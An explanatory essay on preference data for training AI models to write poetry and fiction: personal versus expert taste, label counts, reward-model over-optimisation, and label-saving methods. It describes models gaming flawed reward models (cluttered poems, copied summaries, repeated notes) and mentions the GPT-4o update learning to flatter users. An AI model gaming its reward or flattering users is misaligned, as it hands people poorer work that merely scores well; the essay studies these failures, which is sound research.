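*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) compares predicting each reader's preferences separately with predicting the majority's. Sixty people each chose between 100 pairs of short passages, including poems, old and modern fiction, stories from an online forum and texts by language models. A small model trained on 90 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. When the researchers pooled the choices by majority vote, the best model predicted the majority's choice only 67.7% of the time, about as well as a prompted language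 model that had seen none of the data.

Readers in this study clearly had different tastes. But most of the pairs contained unrelated passages, so a model could do well by learning, for example, that someone dislikes nineteenth-century prose. Choosing between two drafts of the same grief poem takes finer judgment. The two accuracy figures also measure performance on different tasks, and each majority came from only about three readers, since there were 6,000 choices across 2,000 pairs.

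Sahu and Vechtomova (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Artistic Inspiration*, worked with material closer to poetry, a set of 3,025 machine-written poetic lines. They measured features such as imagery, surprise and banality, and trained a small network to predict which lines a particular person would find inspiring. The network was nearly 18 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3 70B, a much larger general model. In the first round of labeling, the two researchers judged the lines themselves. Also, a line that inspires a writer may not belong in a finished poem.

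The practical difficulty is getting enough labels from each reader. Xu, Leandro and colleagues, in *Rushes*, collected 44,226 choices from 8,167 players of interactive stories, which comes to about five per player. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a way to manage with fewer. Developers first train several base rewards on everyone's labels, then estimate only how much weight each reader gives to them:

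r(y for this reader) = w₁ · r₁(y) + w₂ · r₂(y) + …

If one base reward measured fresh images and another measured consolation, a new reader's choices within a few well-chosen pairs could show which mattered more to them. The method picks pairs where the reader's choice is hardest to predict, which works better than picking at random.

### Good taste or the reader's own

People who want models to write better literature disagree about whether to train on personal taste. Some would hire editors and literary scouts, or learn from prizes, reviews and sales. They argue that most readers can't specify what they want until someone has written it, and that literature already has institutions for finding good work. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) takes a similar approach. It defines a creative field as one in which people such as editors, juries and voters decide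 what a work is worth, and gathers 317 million of their judgments on 2.8 million texts.

Opponents reply that hiring better judges only changes whose average the model learns. Readers have different tastes, and under heavy training even a panel of excellent editors would produce one house style. On this view, the solution is to learn each reader's taste, and a developer who discards the raters' identities loses the most useful part of the data.

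The case for personal taste is stronger where readers disagree consistently, and the two-taste example shows what they can lose when their verdicts are pooled. It is weaker where readers would agree if they read more carefully, or where they reward something they would later regret. The GPT-4o update showed how badly a model can behave when it learns from people's quick approval of answers addressed to them. A model trained on a personal reward could also give a reader who likes the ocean poem nothing but similar poems for years. Personal rewards don't remove the problem that Zhao and colleagues identified, either. One reader makes many requests, and a way of answering that is nearly the best for every request can still lose most of its comparisons.

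The two approaches are compatible up to a point. Experts could label the pairs that train the base rewards, and each reader's own choices could set the weights. Readers would then decide how much restraint or comfort they wanted, and experts would determine what counted as good restraint or comfort. But if none of the base rewards can recognize a fresh image, no choice of weights will reward one like the widower's tea.

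## How many labels a task needs

If the second view is right, a few thousand labels should be enough for most tasks, because the model already has the ability and the labels only have to point to it. Under the first view, a task should need more labels when what the raters are judging is more subtle.

A reward model could need many more labels to learn a subtle preference than an obvious one. Suppose it can already detect a fresh image in a poem and only has to learn that readers prefer poems that have one. By a rough calculation, if readers choose the poem with the fresh image 73% of the time, about 35 pairs are enough to distinguish this preference from chance. If they choose it 55% of the time, it takes about 800. But a pair helps only when one poem has a fresh image and the other doesn't. If that is true of one pair in 100, the totals rise to about 3,500 and 80,000 pairs. A reward model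 that must also learn to recognize a fresh image could need far more.

### The first attempts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had GPT-2 continue passages of fiction. Raters picked the happiest of four continuations or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model beat the original GPT-2 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Models trained on 20,000 choices were hardly better, winning 52% and 53% of comparisons with the 5,000-choice models. The paper cites earlier evidence that language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples.

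They then trained models to summarize, using 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000 labels. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label model 79% of the time, but it beat the 30,000-label model only 40% of the time. On news articles, it beat the 15,000-label model 47% of the time and the 30,000-label model 62% of the time. Results varied a lot between training runs, and repeating the runs with human raters was expensive, so these figures don't establish how many labels summarizing needs.

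The summarization models also learned mostly to copy, and more labels from the same raters would probably have rewarded copying too. The models trained on 60,000 labels lifted whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check.

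*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes how the writer Gwern tried the same code on poems and folk tunes between November 2019 and January 2020. He gave up on poems after a few rounds because they took too long to judge and each went wrong in its own way, which made him doubt that a reward model could learn the faults from simple choices. He continued with tunes for about 23 rounds of training and rating, and the roughly 7,400 ratings took him more than 40 hours. In the final blind test, which he alone judged, the trained model's tunes won 44% of the 210 pairs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 51%, which rules out a large improvement by his own taste.

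Gwern thinks the most likely cause was too few ratings, but he lists several others:

- He compared unrelated tunes, whereas Ziegler and colleagues compared continuations of the same passage. When two samples share an opening, the verdict says more about what differs between them.
- He set the training options by experience instead of searching for the best ones.
- He did all the rating himself and never tried to recruit volunteers.
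- A program automatically marked broken tunes as losers. Its verdicts made up about 70% of the final dataset, so the reward model may have learned to detect bad notation instead of dull music.

He guessed that music might need one to ten million ratings. At his pace of about 200 an hour, even one million would take 5,000 hours. No experiment supports that guess, and some of the other causes he listed would have spoiled a larger dataset too.

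In 2023, Pardinas, Huang and Vazquez asked in *Leveraging Human Preferences to Master Poetry* whether human feedback could train a measure of a haiku's quality, and whether that measure could then improve a model's haiku. Models that had only imitated examples wrote haiku that were off topic, made no sense or broke the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Correcting these faults probably takes very different numbers of labels. A program can count syllables without any labels, and raters should easily agree about whether a haiku is on topic. Judging whether a correct haiku is any good is harder and would need most of the labels.

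### Why too few labels can do harm

When a reward model is trained on too few labels, over-optimising a language model against it can make the language model's outputs worse than they were before.

Part of the problem is that high scores are partly luck. Suppose a poem's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves. Then, on average,

gain in quality = gain in score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

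If quality and error vary equally, a poem that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. More labels reduce the error, so more of the gain in score reflects better quality. This kind of error wastes effort, but higher-scoring poems are still never worse on average.

Quality starts to fall when the model writes things unlike anything the raters saw. Suppose raters preferred poems about grief that mentioned one household object to poems that mentioned none. A reward model trained on a few hundred such pairs might raise the score for each object mentioned. The language model first adds the widower's tea, which improves the poem. Then it adds his wife's slippers, glasses and umbrella, which clutter the poem but still raise its score. With many more labels, raters would probably have rejected a cluttered poem in some of the pairs.

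Something similar seems to have happened to Gwern, whose model was writing one note over and over by the end of some training runs. His reward model apparently couldn't identify exact repetition as a fault.

### A curve with a peak

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far quality rises before it falls when a language model is optimized against a reward model. Human raters would have had to provide a very large number of labels, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, optimized language models against those smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

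They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, leaves the language model unchanged, samples n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, they measured the distance from the reference model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in true quality followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

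reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a governs how fast quality rises at first, and b how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | Drafts to choose from | Gain in true quality |
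|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from six drafts gives three-quarters of the maximum gain, and choosing from 22,000 gives no more, because the extra drafts mostly add chances for the reward model to score a draft too highly. If better labels lowered b to 0.2, the maximum gain would rise to 1.25, at about 1,400 drafts.

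Gao and colleagues proposed the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and its value there is b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, with a gain of 1.4. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain to 1.8, so a modest improvement in the reward model makes much longer training worthwhile. The formula can't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

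The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model did not raise this curve. In these experiments it worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their settings. If the result holds generally, a penalty can keep a developer from training past the peak but can't make up for having too few labels.

### What moves the peak

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more labels produced higher peak scores and less over-optimisation. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing.

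Larger reward models also did better and generally improved faster as labels were added, but they didn't get past the 2,000 mark much sooner. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak. The larger model started with better outputs and gained less from the training. This is weak evidence against the idea that a stronger language model needs fewer labels, since the comparison covered only two sizes and used the same reward model for both.

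The figure of 2,000 is probably too low for human raters. The gold model always chose the output it scored higher, whereas people make mistakes and disagree. The setup also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what developers want, such as the one seen with the copied summaries. Gwern had passed 2,000 ratings long before he stopped, so the threshold alone doesn't explain his result.

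Training directly on preference pairs also leads to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. The best-of-n formula fitted about as well, so the study is stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than it is for either formula. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

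Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how a and b change with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for the gain itself. Leaving out constants, the best achievable gain grows as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning is that labels can only help a developer find the best of the outputs they cover, and the best of a large group is not much better than the best of a small one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 poems will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

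To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57% for a straight line. The pattern also held when they flipped about a third of the labels to imitate indecisive raters. This is good evidence for sharply diminishing returns, though the exact curve is uncertain.

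The smallest set of labels covered only two requests and the largest covered 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied requests. Aouad and colleagues also haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or by retraining a language model.

The rule also implies that developers should let a model move only slightly further from the reference model as they collect more labels. The natural logarithm of M rises only from 8.5 for 5,000 comparisons to 10.8 for 50,000. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 6 in the description task and 10 in the happiness task. Gwern thought the penalty was too harsh for music and aimed for 25. That looks far too high for 7,400 ratings, but his tunes were about ten times as long as the continuations in Ziegler's tasks, and longer outputs build up more divergence. His training also collapsed when he went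 back to a stricter penalty.

### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested what happens with far more data than any developer could buy from raters. They took 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, treated the answer with more net votes as preferred, and trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effect of more data depended on what they tested:

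| Type of test | Example | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a well-written answer that is off topic | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Objective | Choosing the correct solution to a mathematics problem | Improvement mainly in the larger models |
| Subjective | Predicting which chatbot answer people preferred | No clear trend |

The last row shows that more labels of one kind can stop helping with another kind of judgment. Most judgments of poems are subjective, but the experiment doesn't show that millions of careful verdicts on poems would be useless. Wang and colleagues suggest that some subjective tests reward features of style, such as length, to which their reward models gave less weight as training went on. If so, flaws in the tests explain part of the lack of improvement. People also voted on answers to questions, many of them technical,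 so the votes may contain little information about taste.

The source of the labels mattered even when their number was the same. A reward model trained on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange correctly predicted people's preferences between chatbot answers 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the same number of pairs from Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Training on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone worked just as well, at 62.9%. The model probably learned from them to recognize something broad that also matters in general chat, such as clarity, but it is unlikely to have learned to recognize good rhythm. In *LitBench*, too, careful selection of pairs mattered more than their number.

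Forum votes can still reduce the number of human labels a developer needs. Wang and colleagues took reward models trained on the votes and trained them further on ordinary preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 pairs. Scores on many tests rose by more than 5%, and the gains were larger when human labels were scarce.

The short-story experiment by Ye and Benton comes closer to poetry. When the small model acted as its own judge, over-optimisation began within a few hundred training steps. Training directly on the expert's scores avoided this but used roughly 150,000 of them. Written feedback produced about 80% of the gain with as few as one-twentieth of the samples, or around 7,500, which is close to the number of ratings Gwern collected. But each sample included detailed reasoning about a story, and the expert was a language model, which could produce thousands of them without fatigue.

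### What labels cost

Most public figures on the price of labels come from companies that sell labels. Lambert describes the market from the buyer's side in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over roughly six weeks, and says that using human data well can take hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. He expects buyers to throw out more of the early batches, while raters and developers are still working out the instructions. He thinks millions of dollars probably go to data that never reaches a final model.

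Lambert gives no price per label and doesn't separate ordinary raters from experts, but assumed wages give a sense of the difference. Suppose an ordinary reader earns $15 an hour and compares two short poems in a minute, which comes to $0.25 a pair. Suppose three experts each earn $100 an hour and spend two minutes on every pair, which comes to $10. The table combines these prices with the rule from Aouad and colleagues, assuming that the number of labels is what limits the gain:

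| Pairs | Best achievable gain, compared with 5,000 pairs | Cost with ordinary readers | Cost with three experts per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.00 | $1,250 | $50,000 |
| 50,000 | 1.13 | $12,500 | $500,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.24 | $125,000 | $5 million |

These figures cover only wages, not recruitment, quality checks or a supplier's profit. The estimated gains are rough because the rule leaves out constants that differ from task to task. Still, spending another $450,000 on experts for a gain of about 13% would be hard to justify unless the first 5,000 pairs had already produced clearly better poems. That money might be better spent on more varied requests and drafts.

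A developer can check whether more labels are worth buying by training reward models on 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 of the pairs already collected. For each of a range of requests, each model picks the best of 100 new drafts, and readers compare the picks without knowing which model made them. If the model trained on 5,000 pairs picks no better drafts than the one trained on 1,250, another 50,000 pairs of the same kind probably won't help much.

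Repeating the test for different qualities would also help decide between the two views. Researchers could train some reward models on labels for rhyme and others on labels for fresh imagery, and readers could judge each model's picks only for the quality it was trained on. If the first view is right, the results for imagery should keep improving with more labels long after those for rhyme have leveled off. If the second is right, both should level off early, provided the language model already writes some poems with fresh images.

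## Ways to get more from a fixed labelling budget

At the wages assumed earlier, $50,000 pays for three experts to judge about 5,000 pairs of poems. A developer who can't spend more can still choose which drafts the experts read, when they read them and whether they explain their verdicts. Some labels are free, because readers and editors have already judged a great deal of writing for their own purposes. Researchers report that such methods cut the number of labels needed by a factor of three to more than ten, but most of their experiments used a model in place of the human rater.

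### Collecting labels in rounds

During training, the model may learn to clutter its widower poems with slippers and umbrellas. The experts can't reject those poems if they judge all 5,000 pairs before training begins. Judging 1,000 pairs first, then 1,000 pairs of new drafts after some training, lets them correct the reward model soon after the clutter appears.

Large developers have worked this way for years. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose preference data came in 14 stages.

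In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how many labels this can save. For their baseline, they first collected all the choices between answers from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, then fitted a reward model and trained the language model. In their own method, they updated both models after every 64 choices and selected which two of 16 answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method did as well as the baseline with 200,000. That saving comes from both changes together, but updating in rounds beat the baseline even when they picked the two answers at random.

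A larger reward model trained on human feedback made the choices in place of people, and it also judged the final results. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels collected their way would match a billion ordinary ones. For that to be true, each doubling of their labels would have to be worth a roughly fourfold increase in ordinary labels, at scales far beyond the 200,000 labels they tested.

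With frequent updates, the model in earlier versions of the method improved for a while and then got much worse. The signal for each answer was its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so a poem with a 73% chance got +0.23 and the poem it was compared with got −0.23. Adding a small positive amount to every signal prevented the collapse.

Few developers could retrain after every 64 human labels, because the raters would spend most of their time waiting. Two or three rounds may be enough. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that spreading human corrections over several rounds improved a reward model's accuracy by up to 4.2% over making them all at once. Splitting the same corrections into even smaller batches made no clear difference.

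Collecting labels in rounds also depends on the developer keeping up with the deliveries. Lambert describes teams whose supplier delivers labels every week whether or not their training is working, so they end up paying for labels on the outputs of a model they don't trust.

### Sending only the hard pairs to people

If a model judge already gets three-quarters of the pairs right, paying people to judge them all is wasteful. The difficulty is finding the other quarter. Xu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, did it by looking for labels that didn't fit the rest:

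1. GPT-4o labeled every pair, using written principles and a few examples.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to score the same pairs.
3. They sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. They trusted the labels with strong agreement. Where the reward model strongly preferred the other answer, they reversed the label.
4. People judged the pairs next to the reversed ones, where mistakes were common but a program couldn't safely correct them.
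5. The researchers trained a new reward model on the human labels and the trusted ones, leaving out many of the doubtful pairs. They repeated each human label several times so that the more numerous model labels wouldn't drown it out. Then they sorted the pairs again.

They tried this on chat answers and on summaries of Reddit posts, with people labeling 6% and 7% of the data. The final reward model relabeled the whole dataset for DPO. The table shows how often a model judge preferred the trained model's outputs to those of the model before preference training:

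| Source of the labels | Chat answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging the hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The same number of human labels helped much more on the hard pairs than on random ones. Xu and colleagues think their method beat full human labeling because it discarded noisy and biased labels.

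The human labels seem to have been unusually consistent, because the final reward models correctly predicted 91.8% of them for chat answers and 89.6% for summaries. With raters who disagree as often as those in the study by Ouyang and colleagues, even a perfect predictor would be right only about 84% of the time. The method might save less with such raters, because a label that doesn't fit the rest could reflect a real difference in taste.

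For poetry, the greater danger is a mistake the judge makes consistently. If GPT-4o always picks the poem with a consoling last line, the reward model will learn to score such poems higher too. The two will then agree strongly on those pairs, so people will almost never see them. Xu and colleagues had people check some of the trusted labels, but fewer than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 10 pairs in 10,000. Reversing labels automatically could make things worse. Suppose the judge usually picks the ocean but once, correctly, picks the widower's tea. That label doesn't fit the pattern, so the program might reverse it.

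A developer can reduce both risks by having people label some pairs on which the judge and the reward model agree. Those labels can also improve the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving model judges nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labeled examples retrieved from a trusted set. A poet's label for one consoling ending could then help the judge assess many similar ones.

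### Using votes and edits

Free labels can save a lot of work. Fein and colleagues used Reddit votes to make the 43,827 training pairs in *LitBench*. The stories average about 550 words, so one person reading 240 words a minute would need about 3,300 hours to read all the pairs, which would cost about $50,000 at $15 an hour.

Besides correcting the votes for story length and posting date, the researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. They then checked whether the remaining votes reflected the writing. A simple model that used only features a person could name, such as introspection, emotional resonance and shifts of tone, predicted the winner 61.2% of the time. So the votes partly reflect qualities of the stories, though these may not be the qualities an editor looks for.

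Even after filtering, the votes are on stories people wrote, not on drafts by the model in training, so a developer can't ask the forum to judge the model's new habits in the second round. Votes are better suited to training a first version of the reward model, which experts can then correct by judging the model's own drafts.

Professional writers' edits stay close to the model's drafts. If a poet cuts a couplet explaining that the widower misses his wife, the developer gets a preference pair with the edited version preferred. The two versions differ only in the couplet, so it's clear from the label what was wrong.

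Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) collected edits of this kind from experts. Fein and colleagues don't estimate how many ordinary labels an edit could replace, but they consider edits well suited to teaching revisions of style and not to judging whole stories. The same limitation would apply to poems, because a poet who edits an ocean poem usually produces a better ocean poem, and the pair doesn't show whether the model should have written about tea. Editing a poem takes longer than choosing between two, so edits save money only if they already exist, as they might in a magazine's files.

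### Building pairs with a known order

A developer can also make pairs of outputs without asking a person to judge which is better. One way is to take a good poem and spoil it, for example by replacing its image of tea with one of waves or by adding a moral at the end. Another is to give the same request to a strong model and a weak one and assume the strong model's answer is better.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach. It used answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as the preferred ones and answers from a version with 0.6 billion as the rejected ones, so the pairs needed no labels. DPO on these pairs raised a model's average score on four benchmarks by 13.7 points out of 100, compared with only 4.6 points for DPO on randomly chosen pairs labelled by a model judge.

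The same pairs worked poorly for training a reward model, raising its benchmark score by 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for the random pairs. They also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar methods. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models. A reward model might learn to recognize the larger model's style, which wouldn't help it compare two answers that both have that style.

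Spoiled poems could fail in the same way. If a model spoils poems by published poets, the reward model may learn only to tell human phrasing from machine phrasing, which won't help it score drafts that are all written by a machine. Spoiling the language model's own best drafts would avoid this, but the two versions might still differ in ways the developer didn't intend. In Lambert's goldfish example, the poem written without the rule about the letter g was also of lower quality. Constructed pairs also work best for faults the developer already knows about, because someone has to think of a fault before adding it.

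### Asking for comments

A comment such as "the last couplet explains what the tea already showed" is more informative than a bare choice because it identifies the weak lines and gives a reason that applies to other poems.

In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write text that fits a given comment, without turning the comments into a reward. For poems, the model might learn which drafts go with "moving but padded" and which with "moving and spare", and a user could ask for the second kind. On summarization, the method matched PPO with 20% of the samples.

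However, writing a comment takes longer than making a choice, and many comments will be too vague to help. Developers who want to use comments in reinforcement learning also need a way to turn them into scores for thousands of new drafts.

### A worked case with short stories

Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment shows how several of these methods work together. Qwen3-8B wrote the stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. The expert's instructions gave it a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musing, but no preference about subjects. It wrote a detailed critique of each story and then gave a score out of 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by 4 or 5 points.

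The researchers compared every method with the 39-point gain from training directly on the expert's scores. They treated that gain as the maximum, because further training made the stories repetitive. Using Qwen3-8B as its own judge recovered only 8% of that gain.

The researchers then tried to teach this weak judge the expert's taste, first by changing only its instructions:

1. The current model wrote new stories, and the expert commented on them and scored them.
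2. Opus 4.1 read 10 of the stories with the expert's and the weak judge's gradings, and wrote a rubric to correct the judge's blind spots. It produced 20 such rubrics.
3. The researchers tested each rubric on 800 stories that the expert had scored, and combined the three that brought the judge closest to the expert.
4. They trained the language model against the judge for 50 steps, averaging six gradings of each story.
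5. The expert scored 100 new stories. If its scores hadn't clearly fallen, training continued. If they had, the researchers went back to the first step, because over-optimisation was hard to undo once it had happened.

The researchers compared the judge with the expert by how far each story scored above or below the average for the same request, because reinforcement learning uses only those differences. A judge can therefore be too generous to every story about the sea without doing harm, as long as it ranks them in the right order.

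In theory, training should help as long as these differences are positively correlated. But the researchers' estimates often predicted further gains while the expert's scores were falling, possibly because stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long.

Rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert samples. Most of those samples went into testing rubrics and watching for over-optimisation, since writing a rubric took only 10 samples. Nearly all the improvement came from the first set of rubrics rather than later revisions.

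Fine-tuning the weak judge worked much better. The researchers trained it to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores, then updated it every few hundred steps with critiques of the latest stories.

| How the judge learned | Expert samples | Share of the 39-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| From rubrics | About 50 times fewer than direct training | Up to 35% |
| From full critiques, with a small budget | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80% |
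| From full critiques, with a large budget | 3 times fewer | 100% |

The small budget began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each later round, while the large one began with 20,000 and added 10,000. A budget three times the size of the small one also recovered about 80%. The researchers attribute the shortfall in both smaller runs mainly to unstable training in later rounds, which better settings might fix. A few hundred critiques would probably not have been enough, because fine-tuning on a small number made the judge agree with the expert less than before.

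The later rounds also seem to have mattered. When the researchers restarted training from the original model, judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the judge from the first round did not. The first judge had seen only the untrained model's stories. The later judges had also learned from more critiques, so the test can't fully separate the benefit of newer stories from the benefit of more data.

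A judge trained only on the expert's scores did worse, leading to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round even with as many samples as the large budget. Comments without scores did as well as comments with scores, given the same amount of data. However, the judge trained on critiques wrote a critique before scoring, while the judge trained on scores gave a number immediately. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than the content of the expert's comments.

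Ye and Benton repeated the experiment with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for AI safety experiments while Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. Fine-tuning the judge recovered the full gain of 18 points with a tenth as many samples. Haiku's unaided judgment already recovered 39% of the gain, and rubrics did no better, perhaps because a capable judge has less to learn from them.

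The main caveat is that both experts were models, so the savings with human experts are untested. Human editors tire, may write shorter comments and often disagree with one another. Another model's critiques might also be easier for the weak judge to imitate than a person's. Ye and Benton accept that their setup simplifies real expert preferences. They also ran each method only once or twice.

Human experts would also save less time than the sample counts suggest. Suppose an editor needs 5 minutes to read and score a story, or 15 minutes in total to write a useful critique as well. Then 150,000 scores would take 12,500 hours, and 7,500 critiques would take 1,875. That is still a large saving, but the hours fall by a factor of less than 7, while the number of samples falls by a factor of 20.

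### When choosing the samples helps

Ye and Benton also tried to choose more informative stories for the expert's feedback. They tested the stories on which the weak judge's repeated grades varied most, and the stories on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method brought the judge closer to the expert than random selection did.

Asghari and colleagues did benefit from choosing their samples, and they measured uncertainty differently. They attached 100 small networks to one reward model and had each predict which of two answers would win. Of the 120 possible pairs among 16 answers, they picked the one on which the predictions varied most. If all 100 networks give one poem a 50% chance of beating another, they all predict that readers are split, and one more label will add little information. A label is more useful when half the networks predict 90% and the other half 10%, because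 it will show which half is closer to the truth. For a request to classify the sentiment of a sentence, this method selected "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison rather than "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

The savings in earlier studies of this kind are estimated at two to five times. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that a selection rule designed for DPO worked well with several models and datasets.

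Melikidze and colleagues found that the best pairs depend on what the labels are for. They collected answers from 30 models, selected pairs in different ways and had a model judge label them:

| How they selected the pairs | Language model's gain from DPO, in points | Reward model's gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Where the reward model was least sure | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Where one answer might be much better than the other | 12.0 | 33.9 |

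The last method trained a better language model with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. For DPO, choosing the least certain pairs worked less well than choosing at random, probably because many of those pairs contained two good answers. DPO would then make one good answer more likely and the other less likely. For the reward model, uncertain pairs did slightly better than random ones, but the researchers treat a difference that small as noise.

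This helps explain why uncertainty was useful to Asghari and colleagues. They used each verdict to improve a reward model, which then picked out high- and low-scoring answers for the language model to learn from, so the language model did not have to learn only from the pairs that were hardest to judge.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used DPO and found little or no benefit from actively selecting which answers to label, compared with choosing them at random. Its method first selected the requests on which the language model's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the reward implied by DPO. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and model judges supplied the labels. Active selection made each cycle take about 20 times as long, though it seemed to prevent some failures in one small model, Gemma-2B. In one set of runs,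 that model's scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection, with huge differences between runs, but did not fall with active selection.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own drafts are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. They may also have had less varied pairs to choose from, because all their answers came from one model, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could pair answers from 30 models of very different quality. Oh and colleagues' measure of uncertainty may not have helped either, because a model that writes about grief in many different ways is not necessarily uncertain about which way readers prefer.

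Ye and Benton ran an even narrower test, comparing the selection methods only for rubrics and examples placed in the judge's instructions, which had room for 5 to 10 stories, and not for fine-tuning on thousands of critiques. Quality varied more between two sets of instructions based on the same stories than it did, on average, between selection methods, so a small benefit from any method would have been hard to detect.

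For poems, choosing which pairs to label is most likely to help when the developer trains a separate reward model and the drafts differ in substance. If all 16 drafts compare grief to an ocean, even the best pair teaches the reward model little about the widower's tea. The developer should also set aside a few hundred randomly chosen pairs for testing, because a reward model's accuracy on pairs chosen for their difficulty doesn't show how often it is right about ordinary drafts.
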